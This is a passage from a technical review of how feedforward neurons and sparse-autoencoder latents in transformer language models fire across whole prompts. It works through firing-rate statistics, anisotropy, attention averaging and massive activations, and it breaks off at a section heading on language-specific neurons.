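Positional neurons make firing rates over a corpus hard to interpret, but the rates would be ambiguous even without them. Suppose five prompts have the same length and three neurons each fire on 20% of all tokens. The table gives the share of tokens in each prompt on which each neuron fires.

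| Neuron | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Q | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| R | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Neuron P fires at every token in one prompt in five, while neuron Q fires at every fifth token. Neuron R fires more often in two of the prompts than in the others, but not at every token of either.

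The variance between prompts separates them. Let $f_d$ be a neuron's share of active positions in prompt $d$ and $f$ its share over all tokens. Since a neuron either fires or does not, the variance of its firing over all tokens is $f(1-f)$. The part of it that comes from differences between prompts is

$$B = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_d(f_d)}{f(1-f)}.$$

For long prompts, $B$ is essentially the intraclass correlation. The denominator is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for all three neurons. The numerator is 0.16 for P, zero for Q and 0.064 for R, so $B$ is 1, 0 and 0.4 respectively. If a neuron fired at random with the same probability at every token, $B$ would be about $1/S$ for prompts of $S$ tokens, or 0.002 for 500 tokens. The mutual information that Voita and colleagues used for position would also work with prompts in place of positions, giving 0.50 for P and zero for Q.

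Neither measure can find always-on neurons, because their share hardly varies from prompt to prompt. A full count also needs $w$, the share of prompts in which the neuron fires at 95% or more of the positions. This is 20% for P, zero for Q and R, and close to 100% for an always-on neuron. The corpus average puts limits on it:

$$1 - \frac{1-f}{0.05} \;\le\; w \;\le\; \frac{f}{0.95}.$$

A neuron that fires on 20% of tokens can be token-wide in at most 21% of prompts. One that fires on 99% of tokens must be token-wide in at least 80% of prompts. But one that fires on 90% of tokens might not be token-wide in any prompt, because it could be silent on every tenth token.

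### Hot neurons and reuse between tokens

Engineers who run large models on modest hardware need to know which neurons fire and when, because they can skip the weights of inactive neurons. They call a neuron "hot" if it fires on a large share of tokens across many texts, which makes its weights worth keeping in fast memory. Reuse between tokens is a separate property. If most neurons active at one token are active again at the next, the machine loads few new weights.

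Szatkowski and colleagues mention both kinds of saving in their review of earlier work. They cite *LLM in a Flash* (2024) on caching weights, and Dong and colleagues, among others, for the finding that the set of active neurons stays fairly stable after the prompt. Either property could be mistaken for evidence of stripes. Four hypothetical layers illustrate what each property can establish. In every layer, 5% of the neurons are active at the average token.

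| How the neurons fire | Firing rate of a single neuron | Chance that an active neuron fires again at the next token | Neurons that fire throughout a 100-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each at random | 5% | 5% | practically none |
| Each in runs of about ten tokens | 5% | 90% | practically none |
| Each throughout one prompt in twenty | 5% | 100% | 5%, different ones in each prompt |
| One in twenty always, the others never | 100% or 0% | 100% | 5%, the same ones in every prompt |

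Hot neurons exist only in the layer where a fixed 5% of neurons always fire. Finding them suggests that some neurons are always on, but not finding them doesn't rule out neurons that stay on throughout a particular prompt. High reuse between adjacent tokens is compatible with both kinds, and also with neurons that fire for a phrase and then stop. If an active neuron has a 90% chance of staying on at each token, it has only a 0.5% chance of staying on for another 50 tokens. Showing that neurons fire across a whole prompt would therefore require an overlap very close to 100% between adjacent tokens, or a measurement of overlap between tokens that are far apart.

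Szatkowski and colleagues measured neuron reuse layer by layer in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that produces a complete text at once and refines it over a series of steps. The overlap between the neurons active at successive steps fell with depth until about four fifths of the way through the network, then rose slightly. Only very early layers had enough overlap for the researchers to consider reusing the active set. These figures compare steps rather than neighbouring tokens, so they are at best a hint that the active set is less stable in later layers.

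### GPT-2: frequent neurons in the early layers

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, asked whether models that differ only in their random starting weights develop the same neurons. They compared five versions each of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium on 100 million tokens. For every neuron in one version, they found the neuron in each of the others whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They measured how far this correlation exceeded the best one they could get from random mixtures of neurons, and called a neuron universal if the average excess was above 0.5.

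In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family. The neurons that passed are easier to interpret than most, and they usually fire less often than other neurons in the same layer. Their input to the activation function is negative most of the time and occasionally very high, which is the opposite of what a stripe requires.

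Nearly all the universal neurons in later layers directly affect the prediction of the next token. Some raise the probability of a set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Others lower the probability of a set, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis. A third group divides the vocabulary in two, for instance by making tokens that begin with a space more likely and the rest less likely. Neurons that promote tokens become steadily more common from about the middle of GPT-2 Medium onwards, but at the very end, neurons that suppress tokens suddenly outnumber those that promote them. This pattern was almost the same in all five versions of the model, and Gurnee and colleagues found a similar one in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

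The suppressing neurons fire far more often when the next token does belong to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues think they fire when such a token is plausible but not certain. If so, they should switch on and off through a text. A year, for example, is a plausible next word only at some points in a sentence. The late-layer neurons with the clearest functions therefore give no reason to expect firing across a whole prompt. But these neurons are a small minority, and the other late-layer neurons may behave differently.

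Gurnee and colleagues also measured firing rates, counting every value above zero as firing. The neurons with very high rates are mostly in the first quarter of the network. Almost all of them have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so when they fire they partly cancel what they respond to. They are also not universal. A corpus average shows that a neuron fires across whole prompts only when the rate is close to 100%, so these neurons are the best available evidence on where GPT-2's always-on neurons are, and they are not concentrated in the late layers. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the results that they do not fully understand. The threshold of zero is a weakness, because GPT-2 uses GELU and many of these activations may be tiny.

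The same study contains good candidates for prompt-specific neurons. One fires only in medical texts, such as research abstracts, and many others always fire on non-English text. Such a neuron would fire throughout a French document, but its average firing rate over a mostly English corpus would be low.

### Firing rates in newer models

In most current models, almost no activations are exactly zero. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 94.8% of gate outputs were exactly zero after training with ReLU, and practically none were after training with SiLU (also called Swish).

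Some recent models do produce exact zeros. Nemotron-H-8B, which combines feedforward blocks with attention and Mamba layers, uses the square of ReLU as its activation function. *BitSparse* (2026) finds that 92.7% of its feedforward values are zero on average, and still 91.8% in the least sparse of 256 batches of text. At most 7.3% of the neurons can therefore fire at every position of a typical prompt, because neurons that always fire are included in the average number of active neurons. The stable share of zeros is compatible with a fixed group of neurons that always fire, but also with a different 7% for each prompt.

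*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports activity by layer for language models built to be sparse. Activity is lowest in the first two layers, then rises to a pronounced peak in the first half of the network, so these models are not evidence that activity rises towards the output. The average across layers is fewer than 30 active neurons per token. Even if all of these neurons stayed active from token to token, an average layer would have fewer than 30 neurons that fire across the whole prompt.

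Within a layer, the token that activates the most neurons often activates more than ten times the average number. The first tokens of a text activate many more neurons than later ones, and the number falls exponentially with position. A plot of a ten-token prompt will therefore show many more active neurons than a plot of tokens 500 to 510 of a long document, for the same layer of the same model.

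For gated models, Szatkowski and colleagues measured critical sparsity, the largest share of a layer's values that can be set to zero, smallest first, while the model keeps at least 99% of its performance. Averaged over the experts in each layer, this share was roughly constant across the layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. In LLaDA-8B it was highest in the early and late layers and slightly lower in the middle, so late layers needed fewer of their neurons than middle ones. Critical sparsity doesn't measure how often neurons fire, because a neuron can be active at every token and still be dispensable, especially if its values are small.

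The design of Qwen3-30B-A3B limits stripes in another way. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains 128 separate feedforward blocks, or experts, and processes each token with only 8 of them. Neurons in the other experts have no value at that token. A neuron can fire at every position only if its expert is used for every token, so at most 8/128, or 6.25%, of the neurons in a layer can be token-wide on any one prompt. Many of the largest recent models have the same kind of design, so their stripes also depend on which experts are used, as well as on the neurons themselves.

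### Dense features in sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers now analyse activations with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a much longer list of units called latents. Only a few latents should be active at once, but some still fire very often.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents in Gemma 2 2B that fire on more than 10% of tokens, which they called dense. To test whether dense latents were an accident of training the autoencoder, they removed these latents' directions from the vectors of layer 25, the last of the model's 26 layers (counting from 0), and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have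 this effect, so the frequent activity must come largely from the model's own residual stream.

The share of dense latents barely changed from layer 5 to layer 23, then rose in the last two layers. This is the clearest sign of an increase near the output in any model since OPT. However, these latents are directions in the residual stream, to which attention also contributes, not neurons in a feedforward block.

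Not all the kinds of dense latent found at the end of the model are candidates for stripes, either. In layer 25, 21 of the roughly 100 dense latents raise or lower the probability of tokens that begin with a particular letter. The one for M fires on about 15% of tokens. Since the likely first letter changes from one word to the next, these latents should switch on and off within a sentence. Another 40% or so of the dense latents lie close to directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts, and some of these latents influence how confident the prediction is.

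Latents that fire on long unbroken stretches of text appear mainly in the middle layers. They tend to come in opposing pairs, and which one fires often changes with the topic. In one text, a latent in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, while its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents fired on healthcare and a press conference.

Sun and colleagues tested these pairs by pushing the model's vectors in the direction of one latent while the model continued a text. A second language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the layer 12 pair, 4% of the cases were unclear when the examples came from the same text, compared with 71% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that such latents may track whichever subject is current, although they do not rule out a general meaning that is hard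 to recognise. If they are right, a unit that is active throughout a passage may carry information about it even though the unit is also active in most other texts.

Frequent latents in a late layer of GPT-2 Small are more closely related to position in the text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) examined several autoencoders for layer 8 of the model's 12 layers and found the same two most frequent latents each time. One fired on about 40% of tokens and was more active later in the text, while the other fired on about 35% and was more active earlier. A third recurring latent fired on about 20% of tokens and seemed to respond to repetition. That rate could mean either that it fires occasionally in most texts or that it fires almost continuously in repetitive ones.

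### Which models show a rise towards the output?

The studies measured different things, so their results are only loosely comparable.

| Model | Measure | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, except the 350-million-parameter model | Dead neurons and firing rates | More active in the second half than in the first |
| Gemma 2 2B | Share of dense latents | Flat in the middle, higher in the last two layers |
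| GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia-160M | Neurons with very high firing rates | Mostly in the first quarter |
| Sparse models of 2026 | Active neurons per token | Highest in the first half |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Critical sparsity | Roughly flat |
| LLaDA-8B | Critical sparsity | Slightly fewer neurons needed in early and late layers than in the middle |

Only the OPT results support a rise in the firing of feedforward neurons, and the main change there comes around the middle of the network. Gemma's rise comes much later and involves a different kind of unit. None of the studies reports $w$, the share of prompts that a neuron fills, for each layer, although each study's activations were enough to compute it by counting each document separately before averaging.

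## How a neuron can come to fire at every position

A neuron applies the same weights at every position, so whether it fires throughout a prompt depends on how much its input varies between positions. Each input vector can be split into a part common to all text, a part common to the prompt, and a part that changes from token to token. This split is arithmetic and works for any model, so evidence is needed only for how large the parts are and whether they change with depth.

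### Three parts of a neuron's input

Let $\mathbf{x}_{c,t}$ be the vector that a neuron reads at position $t$ of prompt $c$, after the usual rescaling. Write $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ for the average of these vectors over all positions of many prompts, and $\boldsymbol{\delta}_c$ for the difference between the average over prompt $c$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. The remainder $\mathbf{r}_{c,t}$ is whatever is left:

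$$\mathbf{x}_{c,t} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \boldsymbol{\delta}_c + \mathbf{r}_{c,t}.$$

The neuron's input weights turn each vector into a number:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\cdot\mathbf{x}_{c,t} + b = \underbrace{\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + b}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}_c}_{\text{prompt-level term}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{w}_{\text{in}}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{c,t}}_{\text{token-level term}}$$

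A ReLU neuron fires where this sum is positive. A large positive constant makes the neuron always-on, and a prompt-level term that is large on some prompts makes it prompt-specific. The token-level term averages to zero over each prompt, but it breaks a stripe wherever it is negative enough to outweigh the other two terms.

Song and Zhong (2023) use a four-part version of this split in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, because they also separate out the average effect of each position. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) isolates position by similar averaging. The three-part split leaves the effect of position in the remainder, where it can produce neurons that fire only in the first thousand tokens of every text. Song and Zhong average the vectors that pass from layer to layer, but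 for a neuron's input, the vectors have to be averaged after rescaling, because rescaling divides each one by a different length.

A gated neuron has two such sums, one for the gate and one for the second factor. Suppose the gate's output is steady at 2 while the second factor varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The neuron then fires at 96% of positions with a threshold of 0.1 on the absolute value, and at 62% with a threshold of 1, although its sign keeps changing. For a gated neuron's value to be steady, both factors need a steady offset.

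### How far above the threshold?

Suppose the token-level term follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the other two terms put the neuron's average input on a prompt $m$ above the threshold. The neuron then fires at a share $\Phi(m/\sigma)$ of positions. If the positions are independent, the chance that it fires at all $S$ of them is $\Phi(m/\sigma)^S$. For 100 positions this gives:

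| Average input above threshold | Share of positions at which it fires | Chance of firing at all 100 | Chance of firing at 95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 84.1% | under 0.001% | under 1% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 0.1% | 34% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 10% | 97% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 87% | over 99.9% |

At two standard deviations, the chance that a neuron counts as "token-wide" depends heavily on whether the definition allows a few misses. The third column is also too low for real text because it assumes that positions are independent. If the token-level term kept the same value for ten tokens at a time, 100 positions would amount to ten independent draws, and the chance of firing at all 100 would be 79% at two standard deviations.

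Three invented neurons show how the terms combine. All have a token-level standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of zero.

| Neuron | Constant | Prompt-level term | Firing rate over all text | Share of 100-token prompts it fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 3 | 0 | 99.9% | 87% |
| L | −2 | 5 in one prompt in five, −1.25 in the rest | 20% | 17% |
| M | −0.84 | 0 | 20% | practically none |

L and M fire equally often, but only L makes stripes. L's constant is well below the threshold, so it doesn't fire on most prompts.

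If the prompt-level term is also normally distributed across prompts, and the constant equals the threshold, the neuron fires at half of all positions. It fires at every position in about 1% of 100-token prompts if the prompt-level term varies as much as the token-level term, and in about 20% if the prompt-level term varies three times as much. A neuron therefore fires throughout some prompts but not others only if its input differs more between prompts than within them.

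### The constant: a direction common to all text

The vectors inside many language models point in broadly similar directions, a property called anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured it with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In GPT-2, the average similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words from different sentences was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 at layer 12. In BERT and ELMo, two other language models, upper layers were also generally more anisotropic than lower ones.

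If all vectors have length 1, the average cosine between independent pairs equals the squared length of their mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, so an average cosine of 0.6 means that $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ accounts for 60% of the squared length. If neurons also had random input weights and $b = 0$, and the vectors varied around $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ equally in all directions, then for an average cosine of $a$, the typical size of a neuron's constant would be $\sqrt{a/(1-a)}$ standard deviations of its input.

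| Average cosine | Neurons with a constant at least 2 standard deviations above zero | At least 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 16% |

An equal number of neurons would be equally far below zero and would almost never fire. The table doesn't predict how a real model behaves, because trained weights are not random, but it shows that a strong common direction could produce many always-on neurons without any of them having been trained to be always on.

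Late layers probably benefit less than the figure for layer 12 suggests. Ethayarajh counts the input as layer 0, so the vectors at layer 12 are the output of GPT-2's last layer, and no feedforward neuron takes them as input. The neurons in the last layer receive vectors that have passed through layer 11 and one more attention block. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured anisotropy on 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia and found an average cosine of 0.64 at layer 11 and 0.89 at layer 12. The value at layer 11 is close to Ethayarajh's value for the middle of the network.

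Timkey and van Schijndel object mainly that the common direction involves very few entries of the vector. Between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominated the cosine in every transformer they tested. At layer 11 of GPT-2, three of the 768 entries accounted for 81% of the cosine. In XLNet, another language model, a single entry accounted for over 99% at layers 10 and 11. That entry averaged 180 in the final layer, while the others averaged about −0.08. They conclude that anisotropy is not a property of the whole space.

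A single rogue dimension can supply a neuron's constant if the neuron's weight on it is large. The more serious difficulty is that rogue dimensions also vary a lot. Timkey and van Schijndel point out that a dimension with a large but steady value would raise every cosine by about the same amount, leaving the differences between pairs to the other dimensions. They tested this by removing the top dimensions and checking how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. At layer 11 of GPT-2, with three dimensions removed, the new cosines explained only 35% of the variance in the old ones. A neuron with large weights on these dimensions therefore gets a large variable term along with its large constant, so its chance of firing at every position may hardly improve.

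Part of that variation comes from particular tokens. Rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to whichever token comes first. Between layers 2 and 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between first tokens was above 0.99. For other tokens it was still 0.623, so the common direction is not just an effect of the first token.

*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) defines isotropy by the covariance matrix, which describes how vectors spread around their mean. Vectors can be perfectly isotropic in this sense even when their mean is far from the origin and their average cosine similarity is high. The paper's finding that less isotropic models tend to do better after fine-tuning is therefore little evidence about $\boldsymbol{\mu}$.

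Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports the effect in character-based language models and in transformers for images and audio, so word statistics cannot be the only cause. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) review explanations that include rare tokens, syntax and the attention mechanism. In their own experiments on models such as Pythia and SmolLM2, they found that training updates were unusually strong along a few directions extracted from the activations. This helps explain why vectors spread unevenly, but it is less clear whether it explains their large mean.

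### The prompt-level term: attention as a running average

A prompt-level term can arise without attention, because the tokens of a Python file differ on average from those of a novel. But both contain commas and digits, and a neuron whose input depends only on the current token responds to a comma the same way in both. To fire at these shared tokens in one kind of text but not the other, a neuron needs information from earlier positions, which only attention can supply.

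In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson shows how this can work in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. An attention block has several heads, each taking a weighted average over the current and earlier positions. Gibson approximates each weight as a factor for the position times a factor for the token there, divided by the sum of all such products so that the weights add up to 1. Some heads spread their attention over a long stretch of text and depend only weakly on the tokens. For these heads, the denominator sums many terms of similar size, so it stays fairly stable.

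If the denominator is treated as fixed, the calculation becomes very simple. The combined input from the broad heads to neuron $j$ at position $n$ is approximately

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\, c_j(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the weight for position $i$ and $c_j(x_i)$ is a fixed contribution from the token $x_i$. Every token votes, and the neuron receives the weighted total. Gibson combined six of the layer's twelve heads in this way and searched the weights for neurons with large contributions. For neuron 704, "favour", "colour", "BBC" and "Melbourne" push the input one way and "favor", "color", "mom" and "Texas" push it the other.

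Such an average is steady because each new token changes it little. With equal weights, the token at position 101 has a share of about 1%. Suppose the contributions in a British text average 0.5 above the neuron's threshold, with a standard deviation of 1 across tokens. If the tokens are independent, the average over $n$ of them has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. At position 4 the input is on average one standard deviation above the threshold, and the neuron fires in 84% of cases. By position 36 it is three standard deviations above, and the neuron almost always fires. Stripes that depend on broad attention should therefore be ragged near the start of a prompt and become solid later. The current token also reaches the neuron through the residual stream without averaging, so the neuron must not be too sensitive to it.

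Gibson's approximation is good, but it typically moves about 5% of the six heads' attention to different positions. The denominators vary with the density of common words such as "the", and computer code produces outliers in two of the heads. The method also fixes the current token as "the" and its position as the middle of the context window, so it identifies what a neuron responds to but doesn't show that the neuron fires at every token. It covers only the first layer.

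Song and Zhong's measurements extend to all layers. They averaged each text's vectors over positions, subtracted the global mean, and compared the resulting offsets. For GPT-2 on web text, the offsets fell into clusters that followed documents or topics, with an average cosine of 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters. For Llama 2, the figures were 0.43 and 0.17 on similar text, but 0.60 and 0.47 on Wikipedia text, where the clusters were much less distinct.

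Ethayarajh's results seem to conflict with this, because words from the same sentence in GPT-2 were no more similar than words chosen at random. But Ethayarajh compared each word with the average vector of its sentence, while Song and Zhong compared averages over as many as 512 positions with one another. Averaging on both sides makes a small common part much easier to detect. Suppose $\boldsymbol{\delta}_c$ accounts for 2% of the squared length of each vector and the remainder for 38%. In a sentence of ten words, the offset would raise the typical cosine between a word and the sentence average only from about 0.80 to 0.81. In an average over 512 independent positions, the remainder would shrink to 0.07%, while the offset would stay at 2%.

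Such an offset may be too small to matter for a neuron with random weights, because its prompt-level term would typically be only a quarter as large as its token-level term. A neuron whose weights lie along the direction that separates two topics could still have a large prompt-level term. Clear clusters of texts therefore show that a model has the information needed for prompt-specific neurons, but how many such neurons it has depends on its weights.

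### Massive activations: large values at a few tokens

Massive activations, which are extreme values in the residual stream, have nearly the opposite pattern to a stripe. They occur in only a few entries of the vector, at the first token and at delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how they arise in Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks if attention and feedforward blocks are counted separately. The fourth block adds the extreme values, the residual stream carries them through the network, and the 62nd block adds values of opposite sign that cancel them.

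In the early block that creates massive activations, some neurons have gate weights nearly parallel to their second set of input weights. When a vector points along this direction, both factors are large, so the neuron's value grows with the square of the alignment. This happens for almost any first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried the whole vocabulary of Llama 2 7B in first position, and 99.65% of the tokens produced a massive activation. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block transforms it in the same way in every prompt. The neurons responsible have one huge value and ordinary values at other positions, so they can dominate a plot without firing at every position.

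A massive activation also limits how much other neurons' values can vary at that position. If a vector has 4,096 entries, all about 1 in size except one of 1,000, the normalisation step rescales it to a length of 64, which reduces the ordinary entries to about 0.06. The result is almost the same vector for any token. A neuron in the middle of the network therefore has nearly the same value at the first token of every prompt, whatever that token is.

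Near-constant vectors also make good attention sinks, which may be another source of a neuron's constant. A head that attends to a sink from every position adds nearly the same vector at each one, in every prompt. How much this contributes depends on the size of that vector. It doesn't require massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different normalisation and found that one variant reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, while the measure of attention sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%.

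Very long vectors at the first token could also explain an odd result in Ethayarajh's sentence measurements. If all vectors had equal length and an average cosine of 0.6 with one another, their average cosine with the sentence average would be at least 0.77, even if being in the same sentence did not make words' vectors more similar. In GPT-2, the cosine with the sentence average was instead about the same as the cosine between random pairs. One vector much longer than the rest could produce this result by dominating the average. Song and Zhong left out the first token because it distorted their plots, and when Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's analyses without the rogue dimensions, the results changed greatly. The absence of a sentence-level effect in GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence against a prompt-level term.

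### Do preceding tokens outweigh the current one?

In *First Activations Matter*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) make the much stronger claim that the preceding tokens influence which neurons activate far more than the meaning of the current token does, an effect they call "activation inertia". If they are right, the token-level term is usually small. They offer proofs, but the proofs do not establish the claim.

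The opening claim is that training tends to shrink positive activations, which makes models sparse. The derivation assumes that the weights after the activation function are random, average zero, and are independent of the correct answer. This assumption is reasonable at the start of training but not afterwards. The claim also does not concern stripes.

Ma and colleagues next define a simplified loss for each token, differentiate it correctly, and add up the gradients. The sum contains a part from the current token and a part from all the earlier ones. They define the importance of a weight by this running total, so importance depends on earlier tokens by definition. (They also drop an absolute value, which is valid only if the gradients are positive.) The same equations hold for a network with no attention, which processes every token separately and in which earlier tokens cannot affect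 later activations. The equations therefore cannot show that earlier tokens have such an effect in a transformer.

The part of the argument about attention relies on "heavy hitters", a small set of tokens that receive much of the attention. Ma and colleagues take the formal definition from earlier work and assume that attention satisfies it, which they call natural. If it does, the attention at every position includes the heavy hitters, but the argument doesn't show how this determines which neurons fire. If heavy hitters also have nothing to do with meaning, as Ma and colleagues say, attending to them might add much the same vector in every prompt. That would favour always-on neurons over a pattern specific to the sequence.

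The final claim, that preceding tokens "far outweigh" the current one, compares two magnitudes that the derivation never calculates. Ma and colleagues write that the mechanism needs further investigation. The claim may still be true of some models, but support for it has to come from the paper's experiments with real and random text.

### Does the account predict more stripes in late layers?

The constant gives the clearest reason to expect more always-on neurons late in a network, since anisotropy generally rises with depth. In GPT-2, however, the steepest part of the rise seems to come too late to affect any neuron's input, and Gurnee and colleagues found the neurons with very high firing rates mostly in the first quarter of that model. A stronger common direction should also push more neurons far below the threshold, so late layers should have more neurons that almost never fire, but in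 the OPT models the neurons that never fire are in the first half.

Song and Zhong found that the average length of GPT-2's vectors grows about 110-fold from the input to the final layer. Normalisation removes the overall length before each feedforward block, so this growth alone is not a reason to expect neurons to fire at every position.

The prediction for the prompt-level term is weaker. The first-layer output of the broad heads can remain in the residual stream, and later heads can average over vectors that are already averages. Ethayarajh also found that a word's vectors in different contexts are less similar in upper layers. But "context" there includes the word's immediate neighbours, which change at every position, so part of this effect belongs to the token-level term. None of this applies specifically to the last third of the network, and the one detailed mechanism, Gibson's, operates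 in the first layer.

Position has less influence near the output, at least in GPT-2. Song and Zhong measured the ratio of the strongest pattern due to position to the strongest pattern in the vectors overall, after subtracting the global mean. On web text, the ratio was above 0.97 up to layer 8, then fell to 0.48 at layer 11 and 0.08 at layer 12. Neurons that fire throughout a short prompt only because the prompt is short should therefore be less common in late layers.

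The token-level term probably makes late stripes less likely too. The last layers help predict the next token, and the right prediction changes at almost every position. Unless the constant or the prompt-level term grows at least as fast as this variation, neurons in late layers should fire less steadily than those in middle layers.

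## Tests with altered text and with untrained models

If a stripe reflects the subject of a prompt, it should disappear when the prompt has no subject. In the one published test on long sequences, the stripes remained when the researchers shuffled the text, and even when they used random tokens. Other studies have found neurons that do follow a property of the whole text, such as its language. Nobody appears to have counted stripes in an untrained model, so it is still unclear whether a model needs any training to produce them.

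### Shuffled and random tokens

Dong and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a sample of WikiText, the same tokens in shuffled order, and a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. They plotted the relative activations in layer 18 for the first 512 tokens of each. Streaks appear in all three plots, "perhaps even more consistently" in the altered sequences than in the original. They suggest that something in language makes activations more varied, and they leave the cause to future work.

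The results with random tokens are stronger evidence than those with shuffled text against the idea that a stripe represents the prompt's topic. A shuffled article about birds still contains "wing", "nest" and "feather", so a neuron that adds up contributions from separate words, as in Gibson's account of GPT-2's first layer, would receive nearly the same total in any order. A random sequence has no topic, yet some neurons stay strongly active throughout it.

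However, the streaks on ordinary text may still be related to its topic, because Dong and colleagues do not report whether the same neurons form the streaks in all three plots. If they do, always-on neurons are the natural explanation. If they don't, the neurons active on the article could be responding to its topic, while those active on random tokens might be responding to another property of the whole prompt, its mix of unrelated words, code fragments and writing systems.

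The altered text may look more consistent because it has a smaller token-level term. In ordinary prose, a token often completes a phrase or makes a particular next word likely, and neurons that respond to these events switch on and off. A random sequence contains few recognisable phrases and gives the model little basis for predicting the next token. Nobody has tested this explanation.

The difference in consistency was judged by eye from one sequence of each kind. It also comes from a single layer, layer 18 of 28, in the model where Dong and colleagues found flocking easier to see. That layer lies just before the last third of the network, so the test does not cover late layers.

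### The same tokens alone and in sequence

Ma and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of context by processing the same tokens with and without it. They took the first 16 tokens from the first entry of XSum, a collection of news articles with summaries, and plotted the active neurons for each token on its own and for all 16 as a sentence. They did the same with four random tokens. They do not name the model or layer used for these plots, although their main experiments used six models with 350 million to 8 billion parameters.

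They conclude that preceding tokens influence which neurons are active, especially in random sequences. In a larger set of plots, they again found more noticeable stripes when the model processed the tokens together. But they say of the plots for real sentences that "neither is very pronounced".

The four-token plots are too short to show that random words strengthen the effect. Suppose a layer has 11,008 neurons, as in Llama 2 7B, and each fires independently at half of the positions. On average, about 688 of them would fire at all four tokens by chance, but only 0.2 would fire at all tokens of a 16-token prompt. Comparing the same tokens alone and together is fairer, but it changes each token's position as well as its context. A token on its own is in the first position unless a start marker precedes it, and many models produce nearly the same vector in that position whatever the token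 is. This would create stripes in the single-token plot and hide part of the effect of context.

Ma and colleagues also compared activation patterns for 13 short texts, most of them variants of "### Article: Almost one million people visited the city". When they kept the opening "### Article:" and changed "Almost" to "Nearly" or "Less than", or "city" to "restaurant", the pattern was closer to the original's than to the patterns for versions without the full opening. They take this as evidence that earlier tokens matter more than the meaning of the current one.

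In a model where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, two prompts produce identical activations at every position before the first token that differs. The original and the "restaurant" version therefore match at every position before the last word, while removing "###" can change the activations at every position. If the comparison pooled all positions, prompts with the same opening would score as similar regardless of what the neurons responded to. The experiments show that context affects activations, which is expected, but they do not show that context matters more than the current token.

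### Context neurons in Pythia

The best evidence that single neurons can track a property of the whole text comes from comparing their responses to the same token in different kinds of text. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, 2023) looked for such "context neurons" in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They averaged each neuron's activations over a sequence and trained classifiers to predict the sequence's language, programming language or source from one or a few neurons. A neuron that fires only on French nouns could be enough to identify French text this way, so they also recorded the activations token by token.

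Some neurons are active almost exclusively on French text, on code in the programming language Go, or on documents from the US Patent Office. The word "return" is a keyword in many programming languages, but neuron 3108 in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model fires on it only in Go code. The token is the same in every language, so the difference must come from the surrounding text, as it would with a prompt-level term.

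Context neurons are mostly in the middle layers, and their stripes have gaps. Many code neurons do not fire inside comments, so a heavily commented program would break up the stripe. The French neuron also fires on French names in non-French texts.

A good score does not prove that a neuron is selective. One neuron seemed to detect the titles of research papers, with an F1 score above 0.95 (F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, with a maximum of 1). But more than half of its activations turned out to be on section titles, and the test data contained too few of these to affect the score. Likewise, a neuron that seems to respond only to French could also respond to something the test texts hardly contain.

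### Language-specific neurons

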